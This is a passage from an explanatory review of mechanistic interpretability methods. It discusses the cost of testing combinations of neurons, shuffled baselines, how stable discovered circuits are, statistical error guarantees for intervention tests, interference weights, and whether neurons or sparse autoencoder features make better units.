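Computing these measures exactly requires a run for every combination of units switched on or off, which is 2ⁿ runs for *n* units. Six units need 64 runs, 20 need about a million, and a community of 128 neurons would need about 3 × 10³⁸. Averaging over a random sample of orders can estimate Shapley values with far fewer runs, but it can easily miss a single decisive combination. If Qin and colleagues' four units were among 1,000 candidates, there would be about 41 billion sets of four to check. The team avoided this by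 testing only the top-ranked unit, the top two, the top three and so on. The four they found are a minimal set, meaning that no three of them are enough to cause collapse, but a smaller set could exist elsewhere in the model.

### Random groups and new data

Six random neurons are a weak baseline for the "an" group because most neurons do little on any given prompt. Shilov and colleagues also built a stricter one by swapping neurons between communities within each layer. The shuffled groups had the same sizes and layers as the real ones, and each neuron appeared as often as before. In a smaller run of the search, real communities covered 9.94% of prompts and shuffled ones covered 2.91%. The choice of partners clearly matters, but the shuffled groups still reached nearly a third of the real communities' coverage.

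There are at least two likely reasons why shuffled groups pass. Some probably contain one neuron that is strong enough to pass on its own. The scoring is also generous, since a prompt counts as covered if any of thousands of groups passes in any of its combinations of layers.

Testing on new data guards against a different error, since a search for the most impressive groups on one set of prompts can pick groups that look good only by chance. Coverage in Llama-3.1-8B was 10.2% on the prompts used to build the communities and 10.3% on new ones, so this error appears to be small there. Qin and colleagues chose their units using a single 30-token passage and measured the collapse on 1,000 other texts, which is also a fair test. The 100 prompts used to test combinations of "an" neurons were less independent, because the team chose them from prompts on which the whole group had already passed.

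### Unstable groups, stable mechanisms

A search may also return a different group when the prompts change slightly. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the exact effects of connections in GPT-2 Small and found that a connection's effect typically had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its average. When they used attribution patching instead, the standard deviation was often larger than the average.

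The team then searched for circuits in GPT-2 Small and two Llama 3.2 models on 100 resampled sets of prompts. Each set was the same size as the original but repeated some prompts, leaving out about 37% of them. The team measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. The average overlap was 0.561, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections. The overlap was 0.790 with entirely new prompts from the same generator and 0.799 with paraphrased prompts. The team tentatively suggests calling a circuit stable only if its overlap under resampling is at least 0.8.

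Changing the search settings had a larger effect. In one Llama model on the year-range task, two versions of the same method found circuits of 10 and 28 connections that shared only three. Each circuit's output differed from the model's on about 20% of prompts. The circuits for indirect objects in that model gave a different answer from the model on at least 69% of prompts, so the differences between them are little evidence of how a good explanation would vary.

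Redundancy alone can also produce low overlap. In the six-voter network, any three units are enough to turn the output on, so there are 20 smallest sufficient sets. Two of these sets drawn at random have an average overlap of only 0.365, even though every set is correct and the network has one simple rule. An unstable list of units is therefore evidence against the claim that the listed units are special, but not necessarily against the proposed rule.

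Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found something similar in trained models. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task in which the model reads "A B C D … A B C" and must continue with D, varying only how common the task's tokens were in the training data. The circuits differed, and those for rare tokens were larger. But connections that appeared only in the circuits for one frequency range also helped in the others. In every model larger than 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most ranges were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The method can detect a difference in mechanism, since it found one in small transformers that used two separate mechanisms.

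Makou and colleagues also show that loose testing can make a group look better than it is. Researchers commonly keep every outgoing connection of a selected unit. When Makou and colleagues kept only the connections that the search had selected, accuracy was up to 85 percentage points lower. They note that a 2025 study, which checked every candidate explanation in toy models, had already found that several different circuits can all pass the usual tests.

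### Error guarantees

Few intervention studies state how far their averages could be from the true value. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, adapts standard statistical guarantees to these tests. If each of *n* independent tests gives a score between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − *δ* the measured average is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true average. To be 95% sure of an error no larger than 0.05, an experimenter needs 738 tests.

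This guarantee holds only if the experimenter chose both the unit and the number of tests in advance. Someone who tests 144 heads and reports the best one has 144 chances to be misled. The simplest correction divides *δ* by 144, which raises the requirement to 1,732 tests per head. The same correction for all 10,296 pairs of heads requires 2,586 tests per pair. The number of tests per group grows slowly, so checking every combination is hard mainly because there are so many combinations. Stopping as soon as a result looks good also breaks the guarantee, but Asiaee's method allows early stopping by giving each possible stopping point a small share of the total allowed error.

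A version that takes advantage of low variance needs far fewer tests. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 Small, Asiaee restored the clean activity of 13 heads in corrupted runs and recovered an average of 97.2% of the logit difference. It took 102 tests to establish that the true figure was at least 90%. But restoring only the three name movers recovered 96.4%, and 110 tests were enough to establish the same minimum. The result is statistically solid, but denoising late units does not show that the earlier heads are unimportant. The score is also capped at 100%, which hides patches that overshoot.

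A guarantee applies only to the chosen kind of intervention. To test a compressed version of a network that recognizes handwritten digits, Asiaee swapped parts of its internal state between images. The compressed and original networks agreed 99.0% of the time when each part had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 68.9% of the time when that chance was 50%.

### Weak connections that may have no function

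Many weak effects together do not always form a mechanism. Neural networks appear to represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features' directions must overlap. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) point out in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that, as a result, some connections between overlapping features are of no use to the network.

For example, suppose a network has to copy three features but can store only two numbers. It can place the features' directions 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has an overlap of cos 120° = −0.5. The network then has three useful connections of strength 1, from each feature to its own copy, and six unwanted connections of strength −0.5, from each feature to the copies of the other two. If the output sets negative values to zero, the unwanted connections do no harm when only one feature is active, but they also serve no purpose.

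In Olah and colleagues' experiments, two toy networks that started from different random weights had matching useful connections but unrelated interference. Comparing networks could therefore, in principle, distinguish useful connections from interference. Connection size is not enough to distinguish them, because in a more realistic toy network many useful connections were as small as the interference. The team describes all of these findings as preliminary and asks readers to treat them with low confidence.

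*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, also from Anthropic, measured this in a trained one-layer transformer. The model's 2.9 million parameters expand into about 331 million connections between its tokens, positions, features and logits. To find out which were useful, the researchers removed a random sample of 7,765 connections one at a time and measured the change in loss. Removal raised the average loss for 47.6% of them. Pure noise would also split about evenly between helpful and harmful, so that figure alone shows little. But tens of percent of the connections were helpful even when the researchers counted only clear effects.

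Many weak connections have no effect or are harmful, but the useful ones are too numerous to ignore. The researchers estimate that 2.4% of the connections supply 90% of the total benefit, but that reaching 99% of the benefit requires 13.6% of them, or about 45 million.

Strong connections can also cancel each other out. One feature in this model responds to line breaks in code, and its largest positive inputs come from the token's position in the text. The same position information reaches the feature through the attention heads with almost exactly the opposite effect. The two effects add up to a nearly constant value, so position explains little about when the feature is active.

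KL divergence is positive whether a change makes predictions better or worse, so it can't by itself distinguish useful neuron communities from interference. A group that pushes the model toward wrong words could pass all of Shilov and colleagues' tests. They report communities that promote the same token in unrelated contexts, including some where it is wrong. Measuring the loss on the actual next token would separate groups that improve predictions from groups that only change them.

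### Whether neurons are the right units

Because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, many researchers have used sparse autoencoder features as units instead. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two in Llama-3.1-8B on subject–verb agreement, where the model has to choose between forms such as "is" and "are". About 200 neurons reproduced nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb, and removing them eliminated nearly all of it. The same number of sparse autoencoder features did no better.

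Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons favoured features because they treated the entries of an MLP's output vector as its neurons. Circuits built from these entries were about 100 times larger than circuits built from the activations inside the MLP. The MLP's nonlinear function acts on each activation separately, which gives individual neurons a special role that the output entries lack.

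The improved results also depend on a new scoring method that holds attention weights and the normalization scale fixed when it traces effects backward. A neuron that works by redirecting attention or changing the scale would therefore score at or near zero. Such neurons may not matter much for subject–verb agreement, but the same search would be a poor way to find entropy neurons.

The team also studied how an instruction-tuned version of the model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They traced 257 neurons, selected 23 by hand and sorted them into six groups with labels such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Increasing or reversing a group's activity changed the model's answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing the activity of one neuron from the "say a capital" group switched the answer from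 the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions, so some members of a group can have large effects alone.

In a 2026 article for the company Goodfire, Nick Cammarata argued that much of this apparent mixing of unrelated things arises because neurons generalize repeatedly across related patterns. Shilov and colleagues, all affiliated with Goodfire, cite his argument as a reason to study neurons and their circuits directly. Their coverage of about 10% is evidence that small groups of neurons are good units for some behaviours, but it doesn't settle whether they are for the rest.

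Whether an experimenter finds a group or a single unit can depend on whether they test neurons or directions. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the neurons in some communities may repeatedly strengthen one or two shared directions in the residual stream. If the six "an" neurons all write along one direction, then removing that direction after layer 14 would do the same damage as removing all six neurons. The direction would then be a single necessary unit, even though each of the six neurons is replaceable.
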